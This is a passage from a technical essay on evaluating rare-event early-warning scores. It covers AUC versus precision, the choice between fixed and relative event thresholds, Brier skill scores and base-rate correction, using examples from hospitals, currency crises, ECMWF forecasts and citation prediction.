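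Neither AUC nor precision measures how much time staff have to respond. At the high-risk threshold, the median time between the first alarm and the event was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS, 1 for the Epic index and 0 for the Rothman Index, counting events without an alarm as zero. The comparison may be unfair to the Epic and Rothman indices, because staff could see those scores during the study and may have acted on them, while Edelson and colleagues calculated the study's other four scores afterwards.

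### How much an AUC leaves open

Scores with the same AUC can differ much more than these hospital scores do. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the AUC and the true and false positive rates at a single alarm threshold constrain each other only loosely. For example, a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.25 are compatible with any AUC from 0.60 to 0.95. By the same reasoning, the rates of 0.80 and 0.10 in the 1,000-unit example are compatible with any AUC from 0.72 to 0.98.

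Mihelich, Castagnos and Dognin (2024), in *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs*, give a formula for the highest and lowest precision-recall areas that a given AUC allows. For a large number of cases, the limits can be worked out as follows. Let r be the true positive rate, x(r) the false positive rate at the threshold that achieves it, and k = (1 − π)/π the number of non-events per event. As r runs from 0 to 1,

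1 − AUC = average of x(r),

precision-recall area = average of r / (r + k × x(r)).

The AUC therefore determines only the average of x(r), while the precision-recall area depends on where along the curve the false positives fall. With an AUC of 0.90 and a base rate of 1% (k = 99), the precision-recall area is largest, at 0.901, when 90% of the events score higher than every non-event and the other 10% score lower than every non-event. A user could then catch 90% of the events without false alarms.

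The area is smallest when non-events crowd in among the events from the top of the ranking down. At the minimum, shifting false positives from one part of the curve to another no longer lowers the area, which requires r + k × x(r) to be proportional to √r. Solving for the area gives

lowest area = (4/9) / (k × (1 − AUC) + 1/2),

as long as the AUC is at least 0.5 and k × (1 − AUC) is at least 5/6. Here it equals 0.043, and precision never rises above 6.4% at any alarm threshold. An AUC of 0.90 can thus belong to a score whose alarms are nearly all true or to one whose alarms are nearly all false.

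Real scores usually fall between these extremes. If the scores of events and non-events follow normal distributions with equal spread and the AUC is 0.90, a threshold with a false positive rate of 1% has a true positive rate of 30%. At a base rate of 1%, that threshold has a precision of 23%.

Mihelich and colleagues conclude that the area under the precision-recall curve can deserve priority when events are rare. But anyone with the full ROC curve and the base rate can still calculate the precision at every threshold. Davis and Goadrich proved in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (2006) that, on a given dataset, each ROC curve corresponds to exactly one precision-recall curve. Reducing either curve to its area hides the precision at any particular threshold.

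The lowest possible area under the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate, as does its chance level. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) derives this minimum, which occurs when a score ranks every event below every non-event. It is about 0.005 when 1% of cases are events, 0.025 when 5% are, and 0.31 when half are.

### The claim that AUC fails as events vanish

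In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (December 2025), Sotirios Nikolopoulos claims that AUC becomes uninformative as the base rate approaches zero. The paper proposes "rare-event-stable" measures. As events become rarer while the distributions of scores among events and among non-events stay the same, such a measure must keep better models ahead of worse ones, and the alarm threshold that maximizes it must not drift toward always or never warning.

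Accuracy fails the first condition. It equals π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR), so one more percentage point of false positives cancels out 19 more points of true positives at a base rate of 5%, and 99 more at 1%. The most accurate policy moves toward never issuing a warning. Nikolopoulos's main alternative is

M = TPR / (α × FPR + 1 − α),

where the user sets α between 0 and 1 according to how much false alarms matter. The base rate does not appear in M, so the best threshold does not depend on it.

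AUC does not depend on an alarm threshold that could drift. Nikolopoulos objects instead that AUC approaches 1 as events become rarer, which makes very different models look alike. This contradicts the invariance result, because the framework holds the score distributions for events and non-events fixed, and under that condition the expected AUC does not depend on the base rate.

The simulations use two models whose AUCs are both close to 1. For the weaker model, event scores follow a Beta(5, 3) distribution and non-event scores a Beta(2, 8) distribution, both between 0 and 1. Its AUC is 0.976 at every base rate, although the paper describes it as about 0.90. The stronger model's AUC is 0.99996. The weaker model puts about 550 times as many pairs of an event and a non-event in the wrong order, even though the two AUCs are similar. The stronger model has the higher AUC however rare the events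 are.

Nikolopoulos reports a statistically significant correlation between AUC and the base rate. Since the distributions are fixed, the correlation must have a cause other than rarity. According to the paper's appendix, the simulations calculated AUC only for samples of fewer than a million cases. This excludes the two lowest base rates, one in 100,000 and one in a million, where the claim matters most.

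The proposed measure, M, does not solve the problem of false alarms either. If the weaker model warns at any score above 0.5, its true positive rate is 77% and its false positive rate is 2.0%. At a base rate of 1%, 29% of its alarms are true. At a base rate of one in a million, about one alarm in 25,000 is true. With α = 0.5, M is 1.52 at both base rates.

Nikolopoulos defends a measure of this kind by arguing that, in fields such as bank supervision, the cost of missing an event rises in proportion to its rarity. A miss would then have to cost 10,000 times as much at the lower of these two base rates as at the higher. That might be reasonable when comparing ordinary defaults with the collapse of a financial system, but a given firm's bankruptcy does not obviously cost more in a year when few other firms fail.

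The paper's evidence against the F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) is more convincing. Nikolopoulos took a model's forecasts of consumer credit defaults and removed defaults from the test data in steps, lowering the base rate from 6.6% to 0.1%. The alarm threshold that maximized F1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across these datasets, though the forecasts had not changed.

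### The claim that AUC depends on class proportions

In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) review early warnings of tipping points, which are abrupt and often hard-to-reverse changes in systems such as ocean circulation. They write that AUC itself "is sensitive to the relative proportions" of events and non-events in the test data. They recommend informedness because, they say, it does not depend on those proportions. Informedness is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which Peirce proposed in response to Finley's tornado forecasts.

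Both statements cannot be true, because AUC is built from informedness. At each false positive rate, informedness is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. The area under the diagonal is 1/2, so

AUC = 1/2 + average informedness over all false positive rates from 0 to 1.

If changing the class proportions doesn't change informedness at any threshold, it can't change AUC either. The formula that McDermott and colleagues derive for AUC also contains no base rate.

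Adding easy non-events, such as many simulations of a very stable climate, can still raise the AUC, as it did for the antibody program, but it also lowers the false positive rate at a given alarm threshold and so raises informedness. Du Plessis and colleagues are right that a high AUC can mislead readers when events are rare, but it misleads them about how many alarms will be true.

### Objections to the ranking and objections to its use

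When two scores raise the same number of alarms on the same cases, precision and the ROC curve favor the same score. If each raises 100 alarms on the 1,000 units, the score with more hits has higher precision, a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate. A score with a lower AUC can give better alarms only if the two ROC curves cross, as those of MEWS and the Epic index do. The objection is then that AUC gives weight to parts of the ranking that the user will never act on. A tester can answer it by comparing the scores only over false positive rates that users could tolerate. If that range stays the same across test windows, the expected result depends on the base rate no more than AUC does.

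Precision fell from 30% to 7% because there were fewer events to find, not because the ranking got worse. The true positive rate stayed at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 0.10. AUC, partial AUC, informedness and M can't show this fall in precision because they use only those two rates. A user deciding whether the alarms are worth answering also needs the precision and the number of alarms in each test window.

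## The case for holding the share of events constant with z-scores

Precision changes with the base rate, so a tester can make it comparable between years by adjusting the event threshold so that every test window has the same base rate. For example, if the 50 units with the largest falls in income count as events every year and precision rises from 30% to 40%, the rise can't be due to more frequent events.

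Weather forecasters have long defended this practice. Haiden (2014), in *Statistical evaluation of ECMWF extreme wind forecasts*, argues that if an event is a wind above, say, the 98th percentile of the local climate, the number of events is comparable between regions and seasons, and a tester can combine them in one figure. Haiden accepts that an absolute wind speed may be more relevant to damage, but adds that the harm a given wind does depends on how often it blows in that place, because buildings, infrastructure and the natural environment adapt to it.

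AUC doesn't depend on the number of events as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution, but a fixed event threshold can change those distributions. In a recession, units with middling losses cross the threshold and count as events, so the AUC can change even if the score predicts losses as well as before. *From Node2Vec to GPT-based GraphRAG* (2026), which predicts which scientific papers will be among the most cited, reports higher AUCs when it uses a higher percentile to define a top paper. In Haiden's wind forecasts, by contrast, an index calculated from the true and false positive rates fell as the winds became more extreme, and fell faster above the 95th percentile. A tester can't assume that rarer events are easier or harder to rank, so the simplest precaution is to compare windows with equal shares of events.

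Holding the share of events constant also makes measures other than AUC more stable. In tests reported in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, the alarm threshold that gave the best F1-score shifted as events became rarer. Keeping the base rate the same across windows removes this cause of drift.

### From outcomes to events

Suppose that the average unit's income rises by 3% in the calm year, stays level in the typical year and falls by 3% in the recession. In each year the changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A fixed threshold of a 10% fall would then produce 15, 48 and 122 events, close to the numbers used so far. With z-scores, the tester proceeds as follows:

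1. Choose a reference sample. Here it is all 1,000 units in the same year.
2. Standardize each outcome. If a unit's income falls by y, its z-score is z = (y − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the reference sample. In the recession, a fall of 15% has a z-score of (15 − 3)/6 = 2.
3. Choose the cut-off k. For a normal distribution, k = 1.645 leaves 5% of values above it.
4. Label every unit with a z-score above k as an event. This puts the event threshold at m + ks, which is a fall of 6.9% in the calm year, 9.9% in the typical year and 12.9% in the recession.
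5. Count the events and check that they really make up 5% of the cases.
6. Compute the AUC from the pairs within that year.

None of these steps changes the scores, which the forecaster issued before the year began. Standardizing also keeps the outcomes within a year in the same order, because it subtracts one number from every outcome and divides every result by another. It only affects how many of the year's largest losses count as events.

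### A fixed z-score is not a fixed share

The fifth step is easy to skip, because tables of the normal distribution seem to guarantee the answer. Real outcomes often have fatter tails. A common model for them is the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, for which the share of values more than k standard deviations above the mean is

1/2 − (1/π) × (arctan k + k/(1 + k²)).

| Cut-off k | Share above it, normal | Share above it, Student t with 3 degrees of freedom |
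|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| 1.645 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 2.326 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% |

A cut-off of 3 would label about one unit in 1,000 as an event if outcomes were normal and about seven if they were fat-tailed. At low cut-offs, fat-tailed outcomes produce fewer events than normal ones, because a few huge values raise the standard deviation and leave most others within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean. If outcomes were normal one year and fat-tailed the next, with the same mean and standard deviation, a cut-off of 1.645 would yield 50 events per 1,000 units in the first year and 33 in the second. For an arbitrary distribution, the only guarantee is Cantelli's inequality, which limits the share of outcomes more than k standard deviations above the mean to 1/(1 + k²), so a cut-off of 1.645 could label anywhere from none to 27% of units as events.

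A fixed k gives a fixed share only if the standardized outcomes have the same distribution in every window. *Adaptive Thresholds for Monitoring and Screening in Imbalanced Samples* (2025) makes the same assumption when it describes the classical way to limit false alarms in monitoring, which is to standardize each measurement and apply one cut-off to all categories. If the shape of the distribution changes, the tester has to reset k in each window. For the fat-tailed outcomes in the table, a k of 1.36 gives a 5% share and a k of 2.62 gives a 1% share.

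The alternative is to use a percentile directly and label the top 5% of outcomes as events. When the reference sample is the window itself, resetting the z-score threshold k to get 5% selects the same units, so the z-score adds nothing. The z-score is useful when cases have different reference samples, because it puts their outcomes on a common scale.

Percentile cutoffs can also miss the intended share of events because of ties. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) notes that more than 10% of papers may count as the "top 10%" in the first two years after publication, when many papers have the same few citations. Suppose 70 of 1,000 papers have three or more citations and another 80 have exactly two. The tester can label 7% or 15% of the papers as events, but to get 10%, they would have to choose among the tied papers at random.

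### Extreme values that hide themselves

An extreme outcome raises the mean and standard deviation of its own reference sample, which limits its z-score. Take n values and let one of them lie a distance d above the mean. The others must lie below the mean by a total of d. The standard deviation is smallest when they share this equally, each lying d/(n − 1) below. The squared deviations then add up to d² + d²/(n − 1) = d²n/(n − 1), and dividing by n − 1 gives the smallest possible variance. Therefore

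z ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

Among ten observations, no z-score can exceed 9/√10, or about 2.85, so a tester who requires three standard deviations will never find an event among ten countries. Suppose nine countries' incomes fall by 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6%. If the tenth country's income falls by 24%, its z-score is 2.75, and a fall of 90% would raise that only to 2.84.

Larger samples raise the limit, but a single extreme value can still shift the event threshold. In the typical year, if one of the 1,000 units lost all its income, the standard deviation would rise from 6 to 6.8 points and the threshold would move from a fall of 9.9% to a fall of 11.3%. The number of events would drop from 50 to about 31 even though nothing had changed for the other 999 units, whereas a top-5% rule would still label 50.

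When many outcomes are extreme, their z-scores shrink even further. If 120 of the 1,000 units lost everything and the rest lost nothing, each of the 120 would have a z-score of only 2.7. A tester using a cut-off of 3 would record no events that year, even though 12% of the units had lost everything.

Taking logarithms before computing z-scores reduces the influence of extreme values when the outcome is positive and very skewed, as citation counts are. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and takes the logarithm after adding 1 to keep uncited papers in the analysis. Logarithms preserve the order of the outcomes, so they affect which outcomes count as events under a fixed z-score cutoff, but not under a percentile cutoff within the same window.

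### Choosing the reference sample

The same cut-off gives very different numbers of events with different reference samples. For the 1,000 units and k = 1.645:

| Reference sample | Events in calm year | Events in typical year | Events in recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same year | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| An earlier, typical year | 16 | 50 | 126 |
| All three years together | 11 | 38 | 101 |

Only the first choice keeps the share of events constant. The other two apply the same mean and standard deviation to all three years, so each produces a fixed event threshold (a fall of 9.9% or 10.7%) expressed as a z-score. Standardizing against the whole record therefore has the same effect as the rival practice of keeping the event definition fixed.

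A reference sample that moves with the test window can make the swings in the share of events larger. If the tester always used the previous year, a typical year that followed a recession would have only 16 events, because it would be compared with unusually bad outcomes. Longer samples change more slowly but lag behind a trend. Suppose temperatures at a weather station rise by 0.4°C per decade and daily values vary around the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 4°C. About 5.9% of days, rather than 5%, would exceed the 95th percentile of the previous 15 years.

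The lag matters more for rarer events and older samples. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) counts how often temperatures in 2022 exceeded the 99th percentile for 1979–2017, calculated separately for each place, month and hour. With the same assumed warming, about 1.8% of values would exceed that threshold instead of 1%. The reference sample should also come from the same measurements as the outcomes. In the paper's comparison of data sources at the 90th percentile, only 65% of the exceedances in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, were also exceedances in a second source.

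Comparing each unit with its own history changes which units count as events. Suppose the yearly change in income averages zero in both a fishing village and a government town, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the village and 2 in the town. A 15% fall in the village has a z-score of 1.5, while a 5% fall in the town has a z-score of 2.5. With a cut-off of 2, only the town has an event. This makes sense if the village has savings for bad years and the town has none. However, an early-warning score that was good at finding the largest losses could now have a low AUC.

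*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) lists three ways to set the threshold for extreme rain: one threshold for all stations, an annual threshold for each station, or a threshold for each station that varies with the season. The paper says these address slightly different questions and calls the exact choice somewhat subjective. An annual threshold for each station gives every station the same share of events over the year but allows events to cluster in the wet season, while a seasonal threshold spreads them out. The paper uses the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of six-hour rainfall at each station. If its 32 months of forecasts covered a typical period, these thresholds would give about 39 and 4 events per station, so the 99.9th percentile is usable only if many stations are combined.

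### When later data may set the threshold

The mean and standard deviation of the recession year are unknown in January, when the forecaster issues the scores. The tester may still use them in December to label events, because the outcomes were unknown in January too. A threshold that depends on the whole test window affects how the tester judges the scores, but it cannot have helped the forecaster produce them.

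The test window's own statistics do give a score an advantage if they get into the data used to build it. Standardizing an input such as rainfall against the whole record gives each early value some information about later ones. Training labels can leak in the same way. If a forecaster uses a standard deviation for 1970–2002 to classify months of the 1980s as crises, the turmoil of 1997 affects what a model trained on the 1980s learns. The forecaster can avoid this by setting the thresholds for the training labels with data that existed when the score was built, and using the test window's own statistics only for the test.

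A tester can check for leakage by changing every value dated after the scores were due and rerunning the whole procedure. The labels in the test window may change, but if any score changes, later data have leaked into it. This check doesn't reveal whether the tester tried several values of k and reported the one with the highest AUC, so the tester should also fix the intended share before seeing any results.

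Some users need to know at once whether an event has occurred, for example because a contract pays out when it does. They can't wait for the year's mean and standard deviation, so they need a threshold based on past data, even though the share of events will then vary.

### Currency crises

Economists who build early-warning scores for currency crises must first decide which months were crises. Many calculate an index of pressure on the currency, which rises when the exchange rate weakens, the central bank loses reserves or interest rates go up. They count a month as a crisis if the index is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above its mean. Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz used 2 standard deviations in 1995 and 1.5 in 1996, while Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart used 3 in 1998 with a slightly different index.

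Lestano and Jacobs (2004), in *A comparison of currency crisis dating methods*, applied these rules to 2,376 monthly observations from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand between 1970 and 2002. The table below shows how many crisis months they found with the index of Eichengreen and colleagues. Its last two columns show how many to expect from the two distributions discussed above.

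| Cut-off | Crisis months found | Expected, normal | Expected, Student t with 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 106 | 159 | 96 |
| 2 | 62 | 54 | 48 |
| 2.5 | 41 | 15 | 27 |
| 3 | 28 | 3 | 16 |

Lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1.5, as Eichengreen and colleagues did between their two papers, adds 44 crisis months. A cut-off of 3 gives about nine times as many crises as a normal distribution would produce. The shares also differ between countries. At 3 standard deviations, the Philippines has seven crisis months and Malaysia has one, even though Lestano and Jacobs standardized each country against its own record.

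Each country's threshold is fixed over time because that record covers all 33 years. Crises clustered around 1997 and 1998 under every method tested. The z-scores put countries with different volatility on one scale, but they don't hold the share of events constant from year to year, so a tester who compared AUCs for the 1980s and 1990s would still face a changing base rate.

Zhang proposed a moving reference sample in 2001, partly because one volatile period can dominate the statistics for the whole record. Zhang compared each month's change in the exchange rate and in reserves with the previous 36 months and called it a crisis if either change was more than 3 standard deviations in the bad direction. In the six countries this gives 57 crisis months, about twice as many as the index of Eichengreen and colleagues at the same cut-off. Some of the increase arises because a month can qualify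 on either change. The moving sample can also miss a second shock soon after the first. Zhang's rule flagged the crisis in Thailand in July 1997, when the baht lost 15–20% of its value, but not the one in January 1998. This may be because the July fall was still in the 36-month reference sample.

Extreme-value theory offers a way to choose the crisis months without a cut-off in standard deviations. It uses the tail index α, which measures how quickly large values become rare. With α = 3, values twice as large are about eight times as rare. The Hill estimator calculates α from the m largest of n observations:

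1/α = average of ln(xᵢ) − ln(x₍ₙ₋ₘ₎) over those m observations,

where x₍ₙ₋ₘ₎ is the largest observation not among them. Lestano and Jacobs first filtered each index with a time-series model, because the estimator assumes independent observations and turbulent months tend to follow one another. They then started with the 100 largest values, reduced m until the estimate became stable, and treated the remaining m months as crises. Their estimates of α ranged from 2.4 to 4.0, close to the value of 3 for the fat-tailed distribution in the table.

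For the index of Eichengreen and colleagues, this method gives 83 crisis months in total, ranging from seven in South Korea (1.8% of its months) to 26 in Thailand (6.6%). The shares need not be equal because the method uses each country's data to determine where the tail begins. A tester who wants a constant share would do better with a percentile.

Lestano and Jacobs also compared the dates with ten events in the International Monetary Fund's chronology of the 1997–98 Asian crisis. With a cut-off of 3, a version of the Kaminsky index that includes interest rates found eight. The extreme-value method applied to the same index also found eight, but it labeled nearly four times as many months as crises over the whole period. Ten events from one regional crisis can't show whether the extra months were real crises or ordinary turbulence.

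### ECMWF's Extreme Forecast Index

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses percentiles to define events when it evaluates its Extreme Forecast Index over many years. ECMWF runs each forecast many times with small variations, and the index compares the resulting spread with the model's usual climate for wind, rain or temperature. An event occurs when a weather station records a value above the 95th percentile of its own climate, calculated from a moving 15-year sample. ECMWF judges the index by the area under the ROC curve, and its headline figure is for wind speed four days ahead.

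Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that this figure had reached its highest value in both Europe and the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. The ROC area for 24-hour rainfall had also risen. The 12-month average for temperature had been fairly flat, but it was higher than for wind or rain, especially for forecasts several days ahead. ECMWF's spring 2026 newsletter still refers readers to that report for the complete annual results.

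The percentiles let ECMWF combine stations with very different climates. In October, the 98th percentile of wind speed is above 15 meters per second at some Alpine stations, usually on mountains, and much lower in nearby valleys. With one absolute threshold, most events would come from windy places. On Haiden's map of a storm in October 2013, a threshold of 16 meters per second confined the event mainly to the sea, while the 98th percentile also picked out places on land. Pic and colleagues caution that adding up hits and false alarms across places assumes that an event means the same in each. They think equal base rates are undesirable when the harm doesn't depend on how rare the event is. Supporters of a fixed definition take this objection further.

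Measurement and sample size limit how accurate the percentiles can be. Magnusson, Haiden and Richardson (2014) note in *Verification of extreme weather events* that stations report wind speed in whole numbers, so many observations tie and the share above a percentile can differ from the intended one. A 30-year record has about 900 daily values for a given calendar month, of which only 18 lie above the 98th percentile. An event at that percentile happens on average once in 50 days, and they acknowledge that in many places such weather is not severe. They also point out that ECMWF's headline figure tests the index against the 95th percentile, although the index doesn't correspond to any particular percentile.

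A constant share of events doesn't make every year equally easy to forecast. ECMWF addresses this in some of its tests by also running an old version of its forecasting system on each year's weather. That version stays the same, so any change in its results comes from the weather. Haiden found that between 2002 and 2013, the current system's advantage over the old one in forecasting wind grew by about the same amount for the 50th, 80th and 98th percentiles. Magnusson and colleagues, who added temperature and rain, found that forecasts improved more at the 98th percentile than at the other two, most clearly for temperature a week ahead.

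The benchmark can change the interpretation of a record result. In the 2025 report, three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone position had their lowest average error so far, but the gap to the benchmark had been roughly constant for several years. Haiden and colleagues therefore attribute the record partly to a more predictable season. The report has no such benchmark for the Extreme Forecast Index, so some of the index's rise could come from easier weather. Anyone testing a score can create such a benchmark by keeping an old version of the score and running it in every new window.

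### DELPHI and papers of the same age

Scientific papers keep collecting citations for years after they are scored, so one threshold for all papers would label too many old ones as important. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2016), in *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality*, corrected for this with a z-score. They calculated the PageRank of 449,935 physics papers published from 1893 to 2009, which gives more weight to citations from important papers. From each paper's PageRank, they subtracted the mean PageRank of the 1,000 papers closest in age, then divided by the standard deviation of those papers' PageRanks.

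To check the result, they divided the papers into 40 equal groups by age and counted how many from each group were in the top 1% overall. A ranking without age bias would put about 112 papers from each group in the top 1%, with a standard deviation of about 10 from chance alone. Under ordinary PageRank, the oldest group had 4.6 times the expected number and the newest had none, and the counts varied 13.9 times as much as chance would explain. After rescaling, they varied only 1.16 times as much. The rescaled values had nearly the same distribution in every age group, so one cut-off could select nearly the same share of papers from each.

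Two simpler corrections worked less well. Dividing by the mean alone failed because the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean also depends strongly on a paper's age. Comparing papers within a calendar year removed much of the bias, but not as much as using the nearest 1,000 papers. A group of 1,000 is a compromise, since a much larger group would mix papers of different ages and a much smaller one would make the z-scores unstable.

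DELPHI, an early-warning system built by James Weis and Joseph Jacobson at MIT to identify important research, defines its events with a time-adjusted measure of this kind. According to MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research*, an event is a paper in the top 5% on the measure five years after publication. These papers are worth finding because they account for 35% of the total impact in the network, and their average impact is about ten times that of the other 95%. The 5% threshold is a choice, and DELPHI can also use the top 1, 10 or 15%. A tester who compares DELPHI's AUC across periods should use the same percentage for each.

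The five-year wait also limits the training data. A model that scores papers at the start of 2012 can train only on papers published before 2007, because the outcomes of later papers are still incomplete. Training on papers from 2009 with labels from 2014 would use information that was not available when the scores were due.

Other projects compute percentiles within different groups, so they hold different shares constant. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* defines a hit as a paper in the top 5% for citations in its field and year, so every field has the same share of hits. *Breakthrough Asymmetries across Disciplines and Countries* (2025) defines breakthroughs as the top 5% of all papers published in a year, on a measure that compares each paper's citations with those of papers cited alongside it. It then counts the breakthroughs in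 each subfield, which would reveal no differences in their rates if every subfield had the same share by definition.

The comparison group can also be the papers from a single month. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), a tool for finding promising new papers, examined closely related papers that share a first author and appeared in a burst. These papers reached the top tenth for early citations about half as often as other papers from the same month (a ratio of 0.49, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.70). Comparing papers within each month keeps differences between months from being mistaken for differences between kinds of paper. It also gives a month with exceptionally good papers no more credit than any other.

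## The case for keeping the event definition fixed

Supporters of a fixed definition object to treating an exceptional year like any other, because harm depends on what happens to a unit, not on its rank within the year. A firm that loses 12% of its income has the same debts to pay whether its competitors lost more or less. A tester who wants to know whether a score warns of financial trouble should therefore set the threshold at a loss large enough to cause it and keep that threshold in every test window.

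The 1,000 units, whose average income rises by 3% in the calm year and falls by 3% in the recession, show how much the choice matters:

| | Calm year | Typical year | Recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that lost more than 10% | 15 | 48 | 122 |
| Events if the worst 5% count | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smallest loss among the worst 5% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 12.9% |
| Events that lost less than 10% | 35 | 2 | 0 |
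| Non-events that lost more than 10% | 0 | 0 | 72 |

If firms start to fail at a 10% loss, 35 of the 50 events in the calm year did no serious damage. In the recession, 72 firms in serious trouble count as non-events, so a warning about any of them is scored as a false alarm.

The relative definition also hides the change in risk. A unit was eight times as likely to lose more than 10% in the recession as in the calm year, yet the share of events is 5% in both years. Users of a warning system would want to know about that increase above all.

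Within-window AUC only compares units within the same year, so a forecaster tested on it alone gets no credit for anticipating an increase in events, even when the event definition is fixed. Supporters of a fixed definition therefore need other measures, most of which need adjusting when the base rate changes.

### Chance in each window

The simplest adjustment is to calculate how many events a random list would contain in each window. A random list of 20 units would contain 0.3 events on average in the calm year and 2.4 in the recession. A forecaster's list of 20 that contains three events therefore has ten times as many as a random list in the calm year, but only slightly more in the recession. The best possible result also changes, because a list can contain at most 15 events in the calm year.

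### The Brier score and its reference

Probability forecasts need a proper scoring rule, which Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, defines as one whose expected value is best when the forecast equals the true probability. The Brier score is proper. For N cases with forecast probabilities pᵢ and outcomes oᵢ (1 for an event, 0 otherwise), it is

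Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

and lower is better. If a share π of cases are events and the forecaster gives every case the same probability p, the score is

π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = π(1 − π) + (p − π)².

The last term disappears when p equals π, so the base rate is the best constant forecast, and its score is π(1 − π). At a base rate of 5% the score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and at 1% it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The score is almost five times better at the lower base rate, although neither forecast identifies which units are at risk. Raw Brier scores from windows with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

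The usual remedy is a skill score, which measures the improvement over a reference forecast. With the window's own base rate as the reference,

skill = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π)).

Constant base-rate forecasts now have a skill of 0 in every window, and perfect forecasts have a skill of 1. Between these extremes, skill still depends on the base rate. For example, the score that gives alarms to 60% of events and 7.4% of non-events can be evaluated at two base rates. At a base rate of 5%, the right probabilities are 30% for units with an alarm and 2.2% for the rest, which gives a Brier score of 0.0406 and a skill of 0.15. At a base rate of 1%, the right probabilities are 7.6% and 0.4%, and the skill is 0.04. The score separates events from non-events equally well in both cases, but this removes a smaller share of the error when events are rarer.

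Wheatcroft also objects to skill scores in general, because they measure progress toward perfect forecasts, which are usually unattainable, and because they can be biased in small samples. In one of Wheatcroft's examples, two forecasting systems have errors of the same typical size, so neither has skill relative to the other. With only ten forecasts, the expected skill score is −0.25 instead of 0. Wheatcroft prefers to report the plain difference between the two scores, which doesn't have this bias. But for rare events the largest possible difference is small, at 0.0475 for a base rate of 5% and 0.0099 for 1%. A tester can avoid both problems by publishing the forecaster's score next to the reference score for each window.

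Nobody knows a window's base rate in advance, so using it as the reference gives no credit for foreseeing a bad year. Suppose one forecaster gives every unit the correct base rate for each of the three years (1.5%, 4.8% and 12.2%), and another always gives the three-year average of 6.2%. Their Brier scores over the whole period are 0.0559 and 0.0579. This small difference is the entire reward for anticipating the recession, and it disappears if the worst 5% of units count as events every year. The better forecaster has a skill of 0 when measured against each year's own base rate. A tester who wants to reward foresight should add a second reference that was available beforehand, such as the average base rate of earlier years.

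### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

If events become rarer, probabilities that were right before will be too high. A forecaster can correct them without rebuilding the score by using odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event. By Bayes' rule,

odds for a unit = base odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the unit's data are among events than among non-events. If the ratio stays the same and only the base rate changes, then

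new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds).

A 10% forecast has odds of 1/9. When the base rate falls from 5% to 1%, the base odds fall from 1/19 to 1/99, so the forecaster multiplies 1/9 by 19/99 and gets odds of 0.0213, or a probability of 2.1%. The unit's risk is about twice the base rate both before and after the correction.

The correction is valid under three conditions. The original probabilities must have been calibrated at the old base rate. The distribution of the data must be unchanged both among events and among non-events. The forecaster must also have an estimate of the new base rate that doesn't come from the outcomes under test. The correction keeps units in the same order, so it doesn't change within-window AUC.

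A fixed event threshold can violate the condition about distributions in a bad year. Suppose the errors in the score's income predictions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, and a recession lowers every unit's income by a further 3 points. A unit with a 10% risk in the typical year then has a 26% risk in the recession, close to the 23% that the correction gives. A unit with a 1% risk in the typical year has a 4.4% risk in the recession, but the correction gives only 2.7%. The forecaster would do better to include the expected fall in income in each prediction and recalculate the probabilities.

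### Emerging research topics

Two studies from 2026 apply fixed definitions to research topics that might suddenly grow. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, uses the same rule for every year of the biomedical database PubMed. A detector lists 20 topics as of 30 June. Three years later, a topic is a "champion" if it has at least 100 papers a year and at least three times as many as in the year before the list. It is a "failure" if its yearly number of papers has fallen by 30% or more.

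Failures made up 3.6% of all tracked topics for the 2017 lists and 15.8% for the 2022 lists, while the share of champions halved. The 2022 lists compare papers from 2025 with papers from 2021, so the end of the surge in COVID-19 research probably explains much of the change. Defining failures as the 5% of topics with the steepest declines would have hidden the increase in failures, because their share would have been 5% in both years.

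Gracia's results also show how strongly chance depends on which topics are eligible. The lists for 2017–2022 have 120 places in total:

| How the places were filled | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| At random from the detector's candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| By the detector | 85 | 3 |

The detector found 47 times as many champions as a random draw from all topics, but only 3.2 times as many as a random draw from its own candidates. Gracia judges the detector by the smaller ratio, which measures only the final choice among candidates and excludes the benefit of narrowing the field to promising ones.

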